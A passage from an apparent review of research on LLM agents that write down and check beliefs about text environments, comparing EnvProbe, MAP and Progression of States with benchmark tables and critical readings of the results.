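| With written beliefs and comparison of steps | 93.0% |
| With the belief reward as well | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement came from writing beliefs down and using them to compare steps. The reward for accurate beliefs adds 3.9 points, or five tasks, but these figures appear to come from single runs, and the full method's average of 93.2% over three runs is almost the same as the score without the reward. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that rewarding accurate beliefs helps.

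In a sample run, the trained agent finished its task in eight steps even though most of its predictions were wrong. Before each action, it wrote what it expected to see. For example, it predicted that a coffee machine would hold an apple, bread, an egg and several forks, but found nothing there. However, its record of where it had been and what it was carrying was correct.

### Choosing which belief to test

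EnvProbe makes the agent test its beliefs during the run itself. Song and Cai designed it for agents that keep a written record of the environment, with one value per entry. The agent also has a limited budget of checks, each of which takes one step. At every step:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. EnvProbe scores each entry in the record.
3. If the highest score reaches a threshold and the budget allows it, the agent checks that entry. The environment returns the true value, and the agent corrects its record and plans again.
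4. Otherwise, the agent carries out the proposed action.

The score is

ρ = c + d + s + u.

Here c is the entry's importance to the task, and d is its relevance to the proposed action. The term s grows with the time since the last check and reaches its maximum of 1 after ten steps, and u is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence. In the house, the agent might propose to break down the locked door. The values below are invented.

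| Entry | c | d | s | u | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chest is empty | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.75 |
| The door is locked | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| The lamp is in the hall | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the agent checks the door first. This removes s and u from the door's score, which drops to 1.6. The chest's score has risen to 1.85 because another step has passed, so the agent checks the chest next and learns about the key. A rule based only on the agent's doubts would have checked the chest last, because the agent is 95% sure that it is empty. If an agent holds ten false beliefs and is confident of six, such a rule can find at most the other four.

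EnvProbe fails if the chest never gets the highest score or if the agent runs out of checks before it does. As written, the rule can also select the same entry repeatedly, because a check lowers s and u but leaves c and d unchanged.

Song and Cai tested GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, in three small worlds that change during a run. One involves calling tools in the right order, and the other two involve moving objects and changing routes. They compared EnvProbe with checking at regular intervals, using the same number of steps, limit on checks and starting conditions for both. In the tool world, the share of correct entries in the record at the end of a run was 0.431 with EnvProbe and 0.313 with regular checks. The corresponding shares in the two spatial worlds were 0.341 and 0.303. In all three worlds, more than half of the record was wrong even with EnvProbe.

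It's not clear that EnvProbe beats never checking, despite the claim in the paper's abstract. In the spatial worlds, the reported figure for an agent that never checked is 0.387, higher than EnvProbe's, but this may be a mistake because the same table has two different values for another method. In the tool world, by the paper's count, none of EnvProbe's checks corrected an error, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of almost 12 points. Song and Cai blame limitations in the scoring. In the spatial worlds, 73.5% of EnvProbe's checks corrected an error, compared with 55.0% of checks chosen at random.

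A more accurate record did not always improve task success. When Song and Cai removed u from the score in the tool world, the record's accuracy rose from 0.431 to 0.488, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. They see this as a conflict between repairing beliefs and completing the task, because both use steps.

### Looking around before starting

MAP tries to give the agent correct beliefs from the start. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, divide the work into three stages:

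1. Once per environment, the agent explores training tasks, learns from its failures and writes up to 15 general rules, such as how to word commands.
2. For each new task, it explores under instructions not to complete the task yet. It then writes a map of where things are and what they do.
3. It attempts the task with the rules and the map in its prompt.

Unlike in the explore-then-act procedure of Ye and colleagues, the agent knows its task during the survey, so it can look for what the task requires. If it reaches the bedroom and opens the chest, the map will show where the key is and the false belief won't form. If it runs out of survey steps first, it may later guess, as before. It could also see the closed chest during the survey and record it as empty, and the false belief would then appear in the map at every step.

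The survey ends when it reaches a step limit, or when the agent has found no new facts for three steps and most of its recent observations are repeats. Observations count as mostly repeats when the average of 1/√N over the last five steps falls below 0.5, where N is the number of times the agent has seen an observation. This takes at least seven steps, even if every observation is identical. The limit in ALFWorld is only 10 steps, so it probably ends most surveys there.

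The agent then has 50 steps for the task. In TextCraft and ScienceWorld, it has 15 steps for the survey and 50 for the task. Liu and colleagues gave the competing agents the same totals, 60 and 65 steps. One of them, CoMAP, had instructions to build a map while it worked on the task. The table shows results for a small model and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from 2026.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | TextCraft | ScienceWorld |
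|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ReAct | 31.8 | 31.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, CoMAP | 39.0 | 37.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, MAP | 61.1 | 71.9 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 96.6 | 98.8 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CoMAP | 97.2 | 99.2 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MAP | 99.6 | 99.5 | 41.2 |

MAP greatly improved the small model's scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had little room to improve in ALFWorld and TextCraft, but in ScienceWorld it scored almost 9 points higher with MAP than with ReAct, a difference of about 18 of the 200 tasks.

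The equal totals leave out the first stage, which takes place before the test, and the competing agents didn't get its rules. Liu and colleagues also tested MAP without each stage, using three Qwen3 reasoning models in ALFWorld. These results allow a fairer comparison:

| Method | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.5 | 69.3 | 78.4 |
| CoMAP | 61.9 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| MAP without the rules | 64.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 |
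| MAP without the survey | 55.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 |
| Full MAP | 71.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 |

Without the rules, surveying first was at most 2.9 points better than building a map along the way, or about four games out of 134, and it was slightly worse for the 8B model. Much of MAP's lead over CoMAP therefore depends on the rules, though using the rules without a survey did worse than CoMAP. Liu and colleagues also report that MAP used about as many tokens as ReAct in ALFWorld, or fewer, because the survey prevented repeated failures later.

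Liu and colleagues also ran MAP with Claude Opus 4.6, another 2026 model, on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3. MAP scored higher than ReAct in 22 games and scored zero in the other three. It averaged about 4.3 out of 100, compared with 0.8 for ReAct. Both averages are far below GPT-6 Astra's later score on the Standard harness, so a survey alone didn't make up for the difference between models.

### Noticing that a run has stalled

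*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents Progression of States (PoS), a framework that checks beliefs as the agent writes them and also checks for signs that the run has stopped making progress. The agent's belief contains the goal, an estimate of the world, a list of what the agent still has to learn, and a list of what it still has to do.

After each observation the agent proposes an update, and a checker called the Belief Sentinel looks for two kinds of error. The update may contradict itself, for example by describing a microwave as both open and closed, or it may conflict with what the agent has observed. The agent then decides how to revise the update. PoS next calculates the health of the belief over the latest updates:

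H = 1 − max [P · max(S, R)]

P is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of updates without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the world state repeats. The outer maximum is taken over the two lists of gaps. Suppose the agent's only gap is the location of the key. The gap has stayed open for five updates, four of which brought no progress. Half of the states were repeats. Then P = 1, S = 0.8 and R = 0.5, so H = 0.2.

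If H is at or below a threshold, PoS restricts the agent's next action. It may rule out an action that changed nothing, break a loop, or direct the agent back to the current gap. If the gap is a missing fact, the agent must look for new evidence next. PoS tries to get stalled runs progressing again while they are underway, whereas the T3 training method ends them.

PoS could catch the false belief about the chest at two points. At step 4, the Belief Sentinel could flag that no observation supports it. If it doesn't, a long search without progress should eventually cause PoS to require new evidence about the key. The agent might then open the chest, but if it still believes the chest is empty, it may search somewhere else. PoS can detect that the agent is stuck without identifying which belief is wrong. Luo and colleagues call being stuck in this way "belief trapping", but they define it by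 lack of progress, so the term also covers agents whose beliefs are true.

Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three language models on two sets of tasks that involve carrying out actions, including ALFWorld, and two sets of diagnosis tasks. It had the highest overall score on all four with every model. Its largest relative gain over the best competing method in ALFWorld was 22.68%, which would raise a score of 50% to about 61%. They found that both the Belief Sentinel and the recovery rules contributed, so writing beliefs down doesn't explain the whole improvement.

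### What checking costs

Every check uses a step that the agent could have spent on the task. Song and Cai express this as a ceiling on success:

P(success) ≤ η · (H − P) / K

In this formula, H is the number of steps, P is the number of checks, K is the number of effective actions the task requires, and η is the highest chance that any one action is effective. With 20 steps, 10 required actions and η = 0.6, an agent that never checks has a ceiling above 1, so the formula doesn't limit it. Eight checks lower the ceiling to 0.72. But if better beliefs raise η to 0.9, the ceiling is above 1 again, and the checks may have been worthwhile. The best number of checks therefore depends on the task, and an agent might have to learn when to check, as Paglieri and colleagues' agent learned when to plan.

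EnvProbe's checks always take one step, return the truth and change nothing else. Real checks can take more steps. To check the chest, the agent has to walk to the bedroom and open it. Real checks can also destroy what they test. If an agent heats its only piece of wax to find out whether it melts, it no longer has a solid piece to use. A survey like MAP's has the same problem if the agent moves or uses up objects and the harness doesn't reset the environment before the task.

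A written belief can also do harm if the agent trusts it too much. When *Agent-BRACE* kept the belief model fixed and trained only the policy model, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7%. The trained agent that output only actions and saw its full history averaged 74.0%. Replacing the history with poorly maintained beliefs can therefore be worse than having no written beliefs. Park and colleagues' agents on the grid did not face this risk because they were given summaries instead of writing their own.

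A belief that was true when the agent wrote it can become false. Suppose the chest was empty when the agent looked inside at step 4, and a caretaker put the key there at step 20. EnvProbe's score for the entry rises with the time since the last check, so the agent may look again. Agent-BRACE instructs the agent to lower the label from "confirmed" to "almost certain" after one turn, but no further as time passes. At step 90, the agent could still be almost certain that the chest was empty. MAP's survey is over by then, so its map would still describe the chest as empty.

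Liu and colleagues tested how agents cope with change by moving the target object partway through ALFWorld tasks. The score of a 4B model trained on about 2,000 examples of surveying and then acting dropped from 87.1% to 79.5%, while that of a model trained on the same number of expert runs dropped from 78.2% to 64.8%. The first model was also more likely to search elsewhere after the object had moved. But neither agent seems to have had a map during this test, because their scores when the object stayed in place match their scores without a survey. The result therefore suggests that training on surveys makes an agent more adaptable, but it doesn't show how an agent copes when its own map is out of date.
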